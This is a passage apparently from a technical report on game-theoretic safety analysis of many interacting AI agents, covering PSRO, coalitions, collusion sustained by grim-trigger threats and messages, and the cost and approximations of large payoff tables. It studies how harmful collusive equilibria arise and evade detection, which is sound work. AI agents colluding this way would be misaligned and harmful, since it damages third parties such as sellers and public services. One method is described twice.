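There are usually infinitely many correlated equilibria. Marris and colleagues compared solvers that pick the one with the highest total payoff, a random extreme one, or the one that spreads probability most evenly. The last solver maximises the Gini impurity, 1 − Σμ², and always selects a unique equilibrium. In a two-player trading game where both players get the same payoff, all the exact coarse solvers reached the best possible total, while the traditional PSRO solvers failed to coordinate. The method also found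 the best total payoff in a bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff. These were small games with exact oracles, so the results show that the solvers are useful, but not how well the method works with learned responses.

A safety analyst could use the linear program for maximum harm as the solver, and the convergence guarantee would still hold because it requires only that the solver return an equilibrium of the table. But the final equilibrium may not be the most harmful one in the base game. For example, if the data-feed search starts with only the independent source, no agent gains by moving to the feed alone, so joint PSRO stops immediately, as ordinary PSRO does.

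### When several agents move together

Agents gain by moving to the feed if at least seven of them do it together. If all the agents start out independent and *k* of them switch at once, each of those *k* gets 1 + 0.4(*k* − 1). With six, each gets 3, the same as before, and with seven, each gets 3.4. The harm rises from 0 to 49 when seven switch, and then to 100 as the other three join.

A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, is a profile that no group can leave to the benefit of all its members. In the notation of *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), adapted slightly, σ is a strong equilibrium if for every coalition *C* and every joint change of strategy $\tau_C$,

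$$u_i(\tau_C, \sigma_{-C}) \le u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for at least one member } i \text{ of } C$$

In this game, the harmful equilibrium, all-shared, is more stable than all-independent, which fails this test. All-shared passes because the payoff of any agent that leaves the feed drops from 4.6 to 3, and any agent that stays behind also loses.

Ten agents can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 coalitions, and the Nash condition covers only the ten single-agent ones. When all ten agents play the independent strategy, the 176 coalitions with seven or more members gain by switching. Since the agents are interchangeable, it is enough to check one coalition of each size, which takes ten checks. With five strategies, coalition members may also switch to different strategies from one another, so there are about 9.8 million joint deviations from any one profile. Symmetry reduces these to 1,000 if all ten agents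 start with the same strategy.

These checks need no extra simulation if the table is complete, because it already contains the profile that each joint deviation leads to. An incomplete table may lack that profile, which may differ from the candidate equilibrium in several agents' strategies. An analyst who confirmed that all-independent is an equilibrium by simulating one agent on the feed would still have to simulate the profile with seven agents on it.

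Without symmetry, checking a profile against coalitions becomes hard. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015) considers players on a network who each want to match their neighbours' choices. Deciding whether a profile in these games withstands every coalition of up to *k* players is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for it. The proof encodes the problem of finding *k* people in a network who all know one another.

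Many games have no strong equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) looks for the profile that minimises the largest average gain available to any coalition. Such a profile always exists, but finding it is NP-hard even when strategies can be correlated. An analyst can still use the measure to compare profiles already in hand. For the all-independent profile, the largest average gain is 1.6, which is the gain per agent when all ten move to the feed, although the ordinary regret is zero.

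Strong equilibrium rules out any outcome where a group of players could all gain by agreeing to change their strategies, even if they would immediately break the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out mutual defection because both prisoners would gain by agreeing to cooperate, though each would then have a reason to defect. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, ignores such agreements. According to *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024), it suits players who can discuss their strategies but can't make binding agreements.

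*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) restates the definition, which builds up from small games to large ones. With one player, a coalition-proof equilibrium is the player's best choice. With more players, a profile is self-enforcing if every smaller group's part of it is coalition-proof in the game that remains when everyone else's choices are fixed. A self-enforcing profile is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is better for all the players. Mutual defection is coalition-proof because the pact to cooperate is not self-enforcing. The all-independent profile is not coalition-proof, because once seven agents are on the feed, none of them gains by leaving, either alone or in a smaller group.

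*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* uses a simpler condition that would suit simulation well. A joint deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains and no member could then gain more by changing its strategy alone. The analyst can check the second requirement with ordinary regret tests.

The analyst can add a group oracle to PSRO to find coalition moves that use strategies missing from the table. This oracle trains several agents together against the fixed strategies of the rest and keeps the result only if every member gains. If all agents start out independent, a group of seven or more could discover the feed, which the ordinary oracle never would. Trying every group takes a lot of compute when the agents differ, so it seems sensible to start with agents that share an operator or underlying model, since one update could change them all together.

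### How threats sustain collusion

Agents can also sustain a harmful pattern without a signal or a pact if they expect to meet again. Suppose two agents play the Traveler's Dilemma repeatedly, and each round is followed by another with probability δ. Both use grim trigger, which means picking 5 until the other player picks something lower, then picking 1 in every later round.

If both keep picking 5, each earns 6 per round. An agent that undercuts with 4 earns 7 once and then at most 2 per round. Undercutting doesn't pay if

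$$\frac{6}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 7 + \frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds whenever δ is at least 1/5. Even a 20% chance of another round is enough to sustain a profile that has a regret of 1 in the one-round game. The threat is also credible: once both agents pick 1, neither gains by picking anything else.

The folk theorem generalises this example. (The name reflects that game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.) For each player, take the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can, which is 2 in this game. If the players can observe one another's actions and care enough about the future, any achievable combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than this minimum can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. (With three or more players, the version with credible threats needs a further mild condition.)

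Repeated play can therefore have very many equilibria, from full competition to full collusion, and the theorem can't be used to predict which one the agents will reach. A later section covers what pricing algorithms have learned in practice.

### Threats and messages that training cannot find

Whether an analyst finds such equilibria depends on what the simulated strategies can remember. A memoryless policy acts only on the current situation, so it can't punish anyone for an earlier move. If every strategy in the table is memoryless, an undercutter gains 1 in every round and is never punished, so the analyst will reject collusion that real agents with memory could sustain.

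Giving the oracle memory may not be enough for PSRO to find grim trigger. If PSRO with the Nash solver starts from the strategy that always picks 5, it adds strategies that pick lower and lower numbers until it reaches always picking 1, as in the one-round game. The search then stops, because no strategy, with or without memory, does better than always picking 1 against an opponent that always picks 1. It never finds grim trigger because a threat has no benefit against opponents that don't react to it.

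The analyst can solve this by adding grim trigger to the table by hand. With δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and an agent's expected total payoffs are:

| Agent's strategy | Opponent uses grim trigger | Opponent always picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 60 | 18 |
| **Always pick 1** | 22 | 20 |

Both agents using grim trigger is now an equilibrium, and so is both always picking 1. An agent can get at most 25 by undercutting grim trigger, so training more strategies won't overturn the collusive equilibrium. Grim trigger is the better choice if the opponent uses it with a probability above 5%.

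The simulator's design also affects whether agents can sustain collusion. If the game always ends after ten rounds and the agents can keep track of the rounds, they have no future punishment to fear for undercutting in the last one. Because they will undercut in the tenth round anyway, they cannot use it as a threat to deter undercutting in the ninth, and the same reasoning rules out collusion in every earlier round. An analyst testing for collusion should therefore usually end episodes at random. The agents also need to see enough of one another's behaviour to notice a deviation.

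Once the payoff table includes strategies that make threats, some equilibria may rest on threats that no agent would carry out. Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO's payoff table leaves out the order of events within a game. An agent might threaten a price war that would ruin it too, and if nobody ever tests the threat, the table shows only the profits from collusion. Wellman and colleagues point out that ruling out such equilibria requires an empirical game that represents the sequence of moves, which most work in the field lacks. A partial check is to start simulations just after a deviation and measure whether the punisher would gain by backing down.

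Messages raise a similar problem. Seven agents that can talk could agree to move to the feed, and none of them would then gain by leaving. If the simulator has no message channel, training cannot produce a strategy that proposes the move. Adding a channel makes such strategies possible, but when the other agents neither send nor heed messages, an oracle gets no higher payoff by learning to do either. As with grim trigger, the analyst may have to start the search with some agents that already do both.

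## How the cost grows with the number of agents

Strategies that punish or send messages make the payoff table larger, and every extra agent makes it larger again. The cost of an analysis is roughly

$$\text{profiles} \times \text{runs per profile} \times \text{price of a run} \;+\; \text{response training}$$

All four quantities rise with the number of agents, but at very different rates.

### Counting profiles

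If *n* agents each choose among *k* strategies, there are $k^n$ profiles. If the agents are interchangeable, the count falls to

$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

To see why, draw the agents as a row of *n* dots and use *k* − 1 bars to divide them into groups, one for each strategy. Each profile is then one way of choosing which *n* of the *n* + *k* − 1 positions hold dots. With five strategies, the counts are:

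| Agents | Profiles if all agents differ | Profiles if agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 126 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 10,626 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4,598,126 |

In a large symmetric game with $n$ agents and $k$ strategies, the number of profiles grows roughly as $n^{k-1}$, so it depends heavily on the number of strategies. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, gives the example of a market with 100 interchangeable traders and three strategies, which has only 5,151 profiles. With ten strategies, the same market would have about 4.3 trillion. Cassell notes that before he built software to manage such experiments, the largest games researchers routinely studied had six to eight agents.

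Many games are only partly symmetric. If five interchangeable buyers trade with five interchangeable sellers, and everyone has five strategies, there are 126 × 126 = 15,876 profiles. Agents with identical payoffs can also differ in the harm they cause. Suppose there are ten such agents with five strategies each, but one works for a hospital and its mistakes do more damage. Treating that agent separately raises the number of profiles from 1,001 to 3,575. Averaging the harm over which agent is the hospital's would avoid this increase but hide the worst cases.

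### What one round of PSRO adds

If a round of PSRO takes each agent from 10 strategies to 11, the analyst has to simulate this many new profiles:

| Agents | All agents differ | Agents are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 11 |
| 5 | 61,051 | 1,001 |
| 10 | about 15.9 billion | 92,378 |

The compute needed for response training grows more slowly. Each round takes one training run per agent if all the agents differ, but only one run in total if they are interchangeable. Every training episode simulates all the agents, though, so each run takes more compute as agents are added.

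Bighashdel and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computing needed for training and simulation. One is to start each new strategy from an existing one instead of from scratch. Another is to skip payoff simulations that the meta-strategy solver doesn't use. The uniform solver, for example, chooses its target without using any payoffs. A safety analyst should be careful about skipping simulations, because they would also have recorded harm. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing.

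### A worked budget

Take ten interchangeable agents with five strategies and payoffs between 0 and 1. The analyst wants every payoff estimate to be within 0.05 of its true value, with 95% confidence. The table has 1,001 profiles but 3,575 payoffs, because each strategy used in a profile has its own payoff. The Hoeffding bound from the section on estimation then requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2 \times 3{,}575 / 0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

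runs per profile, or about 2.4 million runs in all. This gives only moderate accuracy, since a profile's estimated regret may still be off by 0.1, a tenth of the payoff range. Halving the error would take about 9.5 million runs. If all ten agents were different, the original accuracy would take about 43 billion.

Whether 2.4 million runs are feasible depends on the simulator. A simple auction takes a fraction of a second, but Wellman and colleagues report seven processor-hours per run for the computer-manufacturing game. At that rate, 2.4 million runs would take about 1,900 years on one processor.

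For language-model agents, the main cost is usually tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Suppose ten agents interact for ten rounds, and in each round every agent reads everything written in earlier rounds and then writes 100 tokens. Each agent reads 45,000 tokens over the run, so together they read 450,000 and write 10,000. The whole budget comes to about 1.1 trillion tokens, which would cost about $1.1 million at $1 per million tokens. Discounts for rereading the same text could lower this considerably, while agents that reason at length before each message would raise it.

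The next table compares this budget with the same experiment for 100 agents.

| | 10 agents | 100 agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,001 | 4.6 million | 4,600 times |
| Runs per profile | 2,400 | 4,100 | 1.7 times |
| Tokens per run | 460,000 | 45 million | 98 times |
| Total tokens | 1.1 trillion | 850 quadrillion | 780,000 times |

Most of the increase comes from the number of profiles. The number of runs per profile barely changes, because the bound grows logarithmically. Tokens per run rise about a hundredfold because ten times as many agents each read ten times as much text. If each agent saw a fixed-length summary instead, such as the latest market price, tokens per run would rise only tenfold.

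### Checking an equilibrium is much cheaper than finding one

Checking whether a pure profile is an equilibrium requires evaluating only that profile and its *n*(*k* − 1) single-agent deviations, where *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the number of strategies available to each. In Cassell's market, 100 traders with three strategies each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ profiles if the traders are not interchangeable, but checking one profile requires evaluating only 201.

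For a mixed profile, the analyst can sample from the mixture instead of simulating every profile that could occur. If 100 interchangeable agents randomise over all five strategies, there are 4.6 million such profiles. In each run, one agent plays a fixed strategy and the other 99 draw theirs at random from the mixture. The regret calculation needs only five average payoffs, one for each strategy the first agent might play. For the accuracy used above, Hoeffding's bound requires 1,060 runs for each average, or 5,300 in total, whether there are ten agents or 100.

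The same runs also measure harm. The analyst averages the harm for each of the five strategies, then weights these averages by the mixture's probabilities. With 100 language-model agents, the whole check would use about 240 billion tokens, compared with 850 quadrillion for the full table. (Rare disasters would need more runs, as before.)

An analyst can therefore test a specific worry directly, such as whether 100 agents would keep using a shared data feed, even when the full payoff table is too large to compute. But this only works for patterns that someone already suspects.

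Sampling can confirm only an approximate equilibrium. Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, give an example where checking an exact equilibrium requires nearly the whole payoff table. They divide *n* players into pairs and have each pair play matching pennies, a two-strategy game in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. In the only equilibrium, everyone randomises evenly, so all $2^n$ profiles are equally likely. Changing one player's payoff in one profile would break the exact equilibrium, so the analyst would have to check essentially all of them. The same change would have little effect on an approximate equilibrium, because each profile is so unlikely when there are many players.

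### How much of the table any algorithm needs

Query complexity is the number of profiles that an algorithm must look up, in the worst case, to find an equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues, 2013) introduced this way of studying the problem, with empirical game-theoretic analysis in mind. The paper places no limit on computing time and assumes that each lookup returns exact payoffs, whereas a noisy simulator would need many runs for each lookup.

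For two players with *k* strategies each, finding an exact Nash equilibrium can require checking the payoffs of all $k^2$ strategy profiles, even in a zero-sum game. The proof uses a version of matching pennies with *k* strategies. One player wins if both choose the same strategy, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both randomise evenly over all *k*. An algorithm that skipped a profile couldn't rule out a different payoff there, and a different payoff would change the equilibrium.

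An approximate equilibrium can take far fewer lookups. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 2*k* − 1 profiles are enough to find one with regret of at most 0.5:

1. Pick any strategy *a* for the first player, look up all *k* replies, and call the second player's best reply *b*.
2. Look up the first player's other *k* − 1 strategies against *b*, and let *c* be the best of all *k*.
3. Have the first player play *a* and *c* with equal probability while the second always plays *b*.

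In a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1, one method takes any strategy *a* for the first player, finds the second player's best response *b*, and then finds the first player's best response *c* to *b*. The first player plays *a* and *c* with equal probability, and the second always plays *b*. Each player's regret, the most it could gain by switching strategies, is then at most 0.5. If both players have 100 strategies, this takes 199 lookups of the payoffs for a pair of strategies, instead of 10,000. But a regret of half the payoff range is too large to show that a pattern is stable. When the regret must be sufficiently small, *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) reports that any algorithm without randomness needs a number of lookups proportional to $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of strategies per player.

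With many agents, even approximate equilibria can take too many payoff lookups to find. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) proved that the number of lookups can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even if each agent has only two strategies and the algorithm can use randomness. Its main result concerns well-supported equilibria, in which agents use only strategies whose payoffs are within ε of the best. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) extended the exponential bound to ordinary ε-equilibria with a fixed ε.

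Babichenko's proof starts with a long path along the edges of a high-dimensional cube. An algorithm that can only check individual corners may need exponentially many checks to find where the path ends. From each path, he constructs a function whose only approximate fixed points, meaning points it leaves almost unchanged, are near the path's end. He then turns the function into a game whose approximate equilibria reveal such a point. An algorithm that could find an equilibrium with few lookups could therefore find the end of the path with few checks.

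These results describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, and they don't rule out a practical search with 100 agents. For agents with two strategies, Babichenko's bound is about $2^{n/22170}$ lookups, which reaches two only at 22,170 agents. It also applies only to errors of about one part in 14 million. Babichenko acknowledges that these constants are poor, and the number of lookups actually needed may be much higher.

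The same result limits how quickly agents can reach an equilibrium by adapting to their payoffs. Babichenko shows that a wide class of learning rules can take exponentially many steps to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. So if 1,000 deployed agents play a game with no helpful structure, the equilibrium an analyst computes may poorly predict their behaviour over any realistic period.

Structure can make the search much easier. Babichenko cites a proof by Goldberg and Roth that the number of lookups stays manageable in games with a short description, although the computation between lookups may still be slow. It also helps if each agent has little influence on the others. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) cites an algorithm for *n*-agent games in which each agent has two strategies and can change any other agent's payoff by at most 1/*n* of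 the payoff range. The algorithm finds a profile with regret of at most 1/8, and the number of lookups it needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

Correlated equilibria are much cheaper to find in games without such structure. Hart and Nisan describe a method that simulates agents learning from repeated play, which, as explained earlier, can lead to a correlated equilibrium. For *n* agents with *k* strategies and a tolerance of ε, the expected number of lookups is at most

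$$\frac{32\,nk \ln(2nk)}{\epsilon^2}$$

With five strategies and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is about 2.9 million lookups for ten agents and 44 million for 100. If the agents all differ, a full table has 9.8 million profiles for ten agents and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for 100, so the saving is modest for ten agents but very large for 100. Hart and Nisan proved that the number of lookups can again grow exponentially if the method lacks either randomness or approximation.

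The method finds only one correlated equilibrium, though, and Barman and Ligett's result means that a more harmful one may be hard to find.

### Searching a small part of the table

Lower bounds on query complexity concern the worst possible game. In practice, payoffs often have patterns that a search can exploit even if the analyst doesn't know what they are. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008), in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*, designed minimum-regret-first search for games where simulating the full payoff table would take too much computation. It always tests a deviation from the profile with the lowest known regret.

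For example, suppose the search in the three-bidder auction starts with all three bidding 0.7, tests lower bids first, and breaks ties in favour of the newest profile.

| Profile simulated | Result |
|---|---|
| Three at 0.7 | Starting profile; no deviation tested yet |
| One at 0.5, two at 0.7 | The bidder that switched gained 7.9 |
| Two at 0.5, one at 0.7 | The next bidder to switch gained 9.4 |
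| Three at 0.5 | The last bidder to switch gained 11.2 |
| One at 0.3, two at 0.5 | Switching from 0.5 to 0.3 gained only 0.1 |

After each of the first three switches, the old profile has a large known regret, so the search moves to the new one. After simulating five of the ten profiles, it has tested both deviations from the profile with three agents at 0.5, since the third profile already covered the switch to 0.7. The regret with three agents at 0.5 is therefore 0.1. An analyst who accepts that much regret can stop there without simulating the other five profiles.

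But the search has not yet simulated three at 0.3, the auction's only exact equilibrium, in which the seller receives about 66 instead of 110. An analyst concerned about harm to the seller would miss this worse outcome by stopping early. With a tolerance below 0.1, the search would continue and confirm that three at 0.3 is an equilibrium after eight profiles.

Searching only some of the profiles often avoids more runs in larger games. If a search of the ten-agent game needed only 50 of its 1,001 profiles, it would take about 120,000 runs instead of 2.4 million, although it could need many more profiles than that.

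Jordan and colleagues proposed a separate algorithm for noisy payoffs, which chooses the next run based on how much it is likely to reveal about the solution. Wellman and colleagues also cite a method that treats possible deviations like slot machines with unknown payouts and gives more runs to the promising ones.

All these methods focus simulation where it is most likely to determine regret. To search for harm as well, an analyst can start from several profiles that already show high harm and keep searching after confirming the first equilibrium. Each new start adds simulation, but it may reuse profiles simulated in earlier searches.

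## Approximations for large numbers of agents, and what each can hide

Even a selective search is slow when each run simulates 100 agents and the table has millions of rows, so analysts often solve a smaller or simpler game instead. Every such approximation ignores some differences between agents or profiles, and a harmful equilibrium may depend on those differences.

### Grouping agents into roles

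A game is role-symmetric if the analyst can sort the agents into roles, such as buyers and sellers, so that agents in the same role are interchangeable. Payoffs then depend only on how many agents in each role use each strategy. Every game is role-symmetric if each agent has its own role, but having few roles reduces the number of distinct profiles. With five strategies, 100 agents in one role have about 4.6 million profiles, while two roles of 50 agents each have about 100 billion.

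Grouping agents into roles loses no accuracy when the agents in each role are interchangeable. But extra roles require so much more computation that an analyst may want to merge agents that are merely similar. *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation* (Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer, 2008) automates this by using data on profiles and payoffs to cluster agents with a similar "strategic view" of the game. The K-Roles algorithm, which Li and Wellman (2020) introduced in *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games*, also learns roles by clustering.

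Merging groups of agents can make a harmful equilibrium appear in the analysis when the real game has none. Suppose that in the ten-agent data-feed game, five of the agents have independent sources worth 5 instead of 3. If all ten share the feed, each earns 4.6, so those five leave. The other five then earn 2.6 on the feed, less than the 3 their own sources are worth, so they leave too. An analyst who merges the groups and averages their payoffs would value every independent source at 4, which is less than 4.6, and wrongly conclude that sharing is stable.

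Merging agents can also hide a harmful equilibrium. If the independent sources are worth 8 for five agents and 2 for the rest, the merged game uses the average of 5, and sharing the feed looks unstable. In the real game, the five agents with poor sources can stay on the feed and earn 2.6 each, which is an equilibrium with a harm of 25.

### Letting a few players stand for many agents

Player reduction keeps all the strategies but shrinks the number of players from *n* to a much smaller *p*. The analyst simulates the full game at a few chosen profiles and uses the payoffs to fill in the smaller game's table. Any symmetric equilibrium of the smaller game, in which all players use the same mixture, is a candidate equilibrium for the full game.

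There are three common reductions: hierarchical, twins and deviation-preserving. Write *u*(*s*; *m*) for the payoff to an agent using strategy *s* in the full game, where *m* lists how many *other* agents use each strategy. Let *c* be the same list for the other players in the reduced game, and let $e_s$ stand for one agent using *s*. The reduced payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hierarchical:}\quad & \hat u(s; c) = u\big(s;\ \tfrac{n}{p}\,c + (\tfrac{n}{p}-1)\,e_s\big)\\
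\text{twins } (p = 2)\text{:}\quad & \hat u(s; c) = u\big(s;\ (n-1)\,c\big)\\
\text{deviation-preserving:}\quad & \hat u(s; c) = u\big(s;\ \tfrac{n-1}{p-1}\,c\big)
\end{aligned}$$

For 100 agents and five strategies, this works out as follows.

| Reduction | The player itself stands for | Each other player stands for | Full-game profiles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, four players | 25 agents | 25 agents | 70 |
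| Twins, two players | 1 agent | 99 agents | 25 |
| Deviation-preserving, four players | 1 agent | 33 agents | 175 |

Suppose one of the four players uses strategy A, two use B and one uses C. Hierarchical reduction takes all three payoffs from one full-game profile, with 25 agents on A, 50 on B and 25 on C. Deviation-preserving reduction uses a different profile for each payoff. The payoff for A comes from the profile with one agent on A, 66 on B and 33 on C; the payoff for B from 33 on A, 34 on B and 33 on C; and the payoff for C from 33 on A, 66 on B and one on C.

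The count of 175 follows from the same picture. The three other players can divide themselves among five strategies in 35 ways, and the player itself has five choices:

$$k\binom{p+k-2}{p-1} = 5\binom{7}{3} = 5 \times 35 = 175$$

Estimating these 175 profiles to the accuracy used in the earlier budget takes about 310,000 runs. For 100 language-model agents, those runs use about 14 trillion tokens, compared with 850 quadrillion for the full table of 4.6 million profiles.

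### What hierarchical reduction gets wrong

Wellman, Reeves and colleagues (2005) introduced the hierarchical method in *Approximate strategic reasoning through hierarchical reduction of large symmetric games*. They were choosing among 35 strategies for an eight-player trading competition. The full game had 118 million profiles, which would have taken 236 million hours to simulate at two hours each. Reducing the game to four players cut the number of profiles to 73,815. They acknowledged that an equilibrium of the reduced game can be arbitrarily far from one in the full game.

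The two-player reduction produces a moderate error in a sealed-bid auction with a known solution. When four bidders draw their values uniformly at random, each bids 3/4 of its value in the symmetric equilibrium. In the reduction, each player controls two bidders and partly competes against itself, so the equilibrium bid falls to 2/3 of its value. This underestimates the seller's revenue by 11%.

The error can be much worse, because the reduced game doesn't show what one agent could gain by deviating alone. Imagine 100 sellers that share 1,000 customers, all of whom buy at the lowest price on offer. A sale earns 10 at the high price and 2 at the low one. If everyone charges the high price, each seller gets ten customers and earns 100. A single seller that undercuts gets every customer and earns 2,000, so the high price is not an equilibrium. In the four-player reduction, 25 sellers have to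 undercut together, so each gets 40 customers and earns only 80. The high price is therefore an equilibrium of the reduced game, even though such a cartel would collapse immediately in the full game.

Hierarchical reduction can also miss real equilibria. Wiedenbeck and Wellman (2012), in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, describe agents that pay to create links in a network. When links are expensive, creating none can be an equilibrium, because one agent's links are not worth their cost. If each player controls many agents, a few players can build a useful network together, so creating no links is no longer an equilibrium. An analyst worried about coalitions might find this informative, but it doesn't cover groups of fewer than *n*/*p* agents.

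### What the other reductions preserve

Ficici and colleagues' twins method and Wiedenbeck and Wellman's deviation-preserving method both keep single-agent deviations. A profile in which all players use the same pure strategy *s* is an equilibrium of the reduced game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game, because both games compare an agent's payoff when everyone plays *s* with its payoff when it alone switches to *s′* and the other *n* − 1 agents stay on *s*. Only sampling error can therefore make either method miss such an equilibrium or produce a false one. In the data-feed game, both methods preserve all-shared and all-independent.

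That guarantee does not extend to mixed equilibria. Twins reduction happens to give the correct mixed equilibrium in the data-feed game because the feed's payoff rises linearly with the number of users. But averaging harm over the reduced game's profiles gives 51.1 instead of the correct 33.3, because treating the other nine agents as a block makes extreme outcomes far too common. With a threshold of 50, the analyst would wrongly call the equilibrium harmful. It is safer to take the mixture from the reduced game and measure its harm by simulating all the agents, with each choosing its strategy independently.

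Deviation-preserving reduction also skips many of the full game's profiles. With 100 agents and four players, the number of other agents on a strategy is always 0, 33, 66 or 99. Suppose the feed beats an independent source only when between 45 and 55 other agents use it. Then 56 agents on the feed is an equilibrium, because each of them shares it with 55 others and gains nothing by leaving, while an agent that joined would share it with 56 and do worse. The reduced game includes no profiles in that range, so the feed always looks worse than the independent source.

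Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the reductions on two kinds of random game and on a simulated credit network, with 250 instances of each. Most had 12 agents and six strategies, small enough to compare with the full game. Deviation-preserving reduction consistently gave equilibria with lower full-game regret than hierarchical reductions that needed at least as many profiles. In congestion games with four reduced players, its equilibrium mixtures were on average 0.022 from the full game's, against 0.117 for hierarchical reduction. (Two different unmixed strategies are 1.41 apart on this scale.)

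The credit-network results were less reassuring, because the distance was 0.640 and the sets of strategies in use differed by an average of 1.6 out of six. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee finding the same equilibrium, and a different equilibrium may cause a different amount of harm. The tests also computed only one equilibrium per game, so they don't show how often a reduction loses the worst one.

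Wellman and colleagues report that Brinkman (2018) used deviation-preserving reduction to study financial markets with up to 216 agents through games of four or six players. He checked statistically that the regret due to the reduction was small compared with the inherent variability of the market models. This is good evidence that the equilibria he found were close to equilibria of the full games, but it can't rule out that the reduced games missed others.

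### Learning the payoffs from a sample of profiles

Regression lets the analyst choose which profiles to simulate, rather than follow a fixed grid, and then fit a function that predicts the payoffs of the rest. *A Regression Approach for Modeling Games with Many Symmetric Players* (Wiedenbeck, Yang and Wellman, 2018) fits a separate function for each strategy's payoff, with the number of agents on each strategy as the input. It mainly uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts a profile's payoffs by giving the most weight to known profiles with similar counts.

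The solver also needs each strategy's expected payoff when the other agents randomise, and summing over millions of predicted profiles would take too long. Sampling profiles gives the right answer on average, but the estimates are too unstable for most solvers. Using only the most typical profile is fast and stable, but biased. The most accurate method replaces the sum with an integral with an exact formula, but it works only for fully symmetric games and one type of Gaussian process.

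In early tests, Wiedenbeck and colleagues found that payoff predictions had low average error but led to surprisingly poor equilibria. The predictions were inaccurate for profiles in which at most one agent used a given strategy, and regret depends heavily on those profiles. Random sampling rarely produces them. If each of 100 agents picks one of five strategies at random, the chance that a given strategy has at most one user is about five in a billion. Deliberately simulating many such profiles reduced the problem.

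The type of regression matters too. Ficici and colleagues used linear regression to fill in their twins games. When Wiedenbeck and Wellman did the same, the resulting equilibria had about ten times the regret of those found with direct simulation, because most of these games have nonlinear payoffs.

*Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games* (Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck, 2019) trains a neural network to map a mixture directly to each strategy's expected payoff against it. The method uses the network to find candidate equilibria, simulates more profiles near each candidate and retrains the network. This improves accuracy near the candidates, but the method may never simulate profiles near an equilibrium that the early model missed.

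All these models assume that payoffs change smoothly with the number of agents using a strategy. In a game of 100 agents, it usually makes little difference whether 36 or 37 opponents use it. But if a system fails when the 37th agent connects, a smooth function will blur the jump or miss it. Harm is more likely than payoffs to jump like this, so a good fit to payoffs is weak evidence of a good fit to harm.

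### Games with a network structure

In a graphical game, each agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and those of its neighbours in a network. If 100 agents each have five strategies and three neighbours, each agent has 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations of its own and its neighbours' strategies, so the whole game needs 62,500 payoffs. Graphical games suit agents that differ by position, such as firms in a supply chain. They don't help with symmetric games, because in those either every agent affects every other or none do.

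The analyst usually doesn't know the network. G3L, another algorithm by Li and Wellman, learns one from noisy simulated payoffs by greedily searching over local interactions, then fits payoffs to that network. They point out that real games won't have exactly this kind of structure. The effects of omitted weak links can add up. If each of 99 other agents lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01, no single link looks important, but together they lower it by 0.99.

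A network learned from payoffs may also omit links that matter for harm. Two agents may have no effect on each other's profits but still overload the same public service when they act at the same time. The analyst should therefore measure harm in the full simulator, not infer it from the learned network.

### Treating the agents as an infinite population

A mean-field game models the population as infinitely many identical agents. Each agent's payoff depends on its own behaviour and on the population's distribution, which no single agent can change. Muller, Rowland and colleagues (2021) adapted PSRO to such games in *Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*.

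Write *J*(π, μ) for the expected payoff of policy π when the population has distribution μ over the game's possible states. If everyone uses π, the population has some distribution $\mu^{\pi}$, and π is a mean-field Nash equilibrium if no other policy π′ does better against it:

$$J(\pi', \mu^{\pi}) \le J(\pi, \mu^{\pi})$$

Ordinary PSRO doesn't carry over directly, because it calculates a mixture's payoff by averaging entries in a table. Suppose using the feed gives a payoff of 1 + 4*x*² when a share *x* of the population uses it. The payoff is 1 if nobody else uses it and 5 if everyone does. For a population split in half, averaging these two entries gives 3, but the true payoff is 2.

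Mean-field PSRO keeps the usual loop but evaluates mixed populations directly. In each round, it searches for a mixture ν of the existing policies that leaves the smallest possible gain from switching to any one of them, then trains a best response to the population that this mixture produces. Muller and colleagues use evolutionary search to find the mixture. With *n* existing policies, the search minimises

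$$\max_{i=1,\dots,n}\; J(\pi_i, \mu(\nu)) - J(\pi(\nu), \mu(\nu))$$

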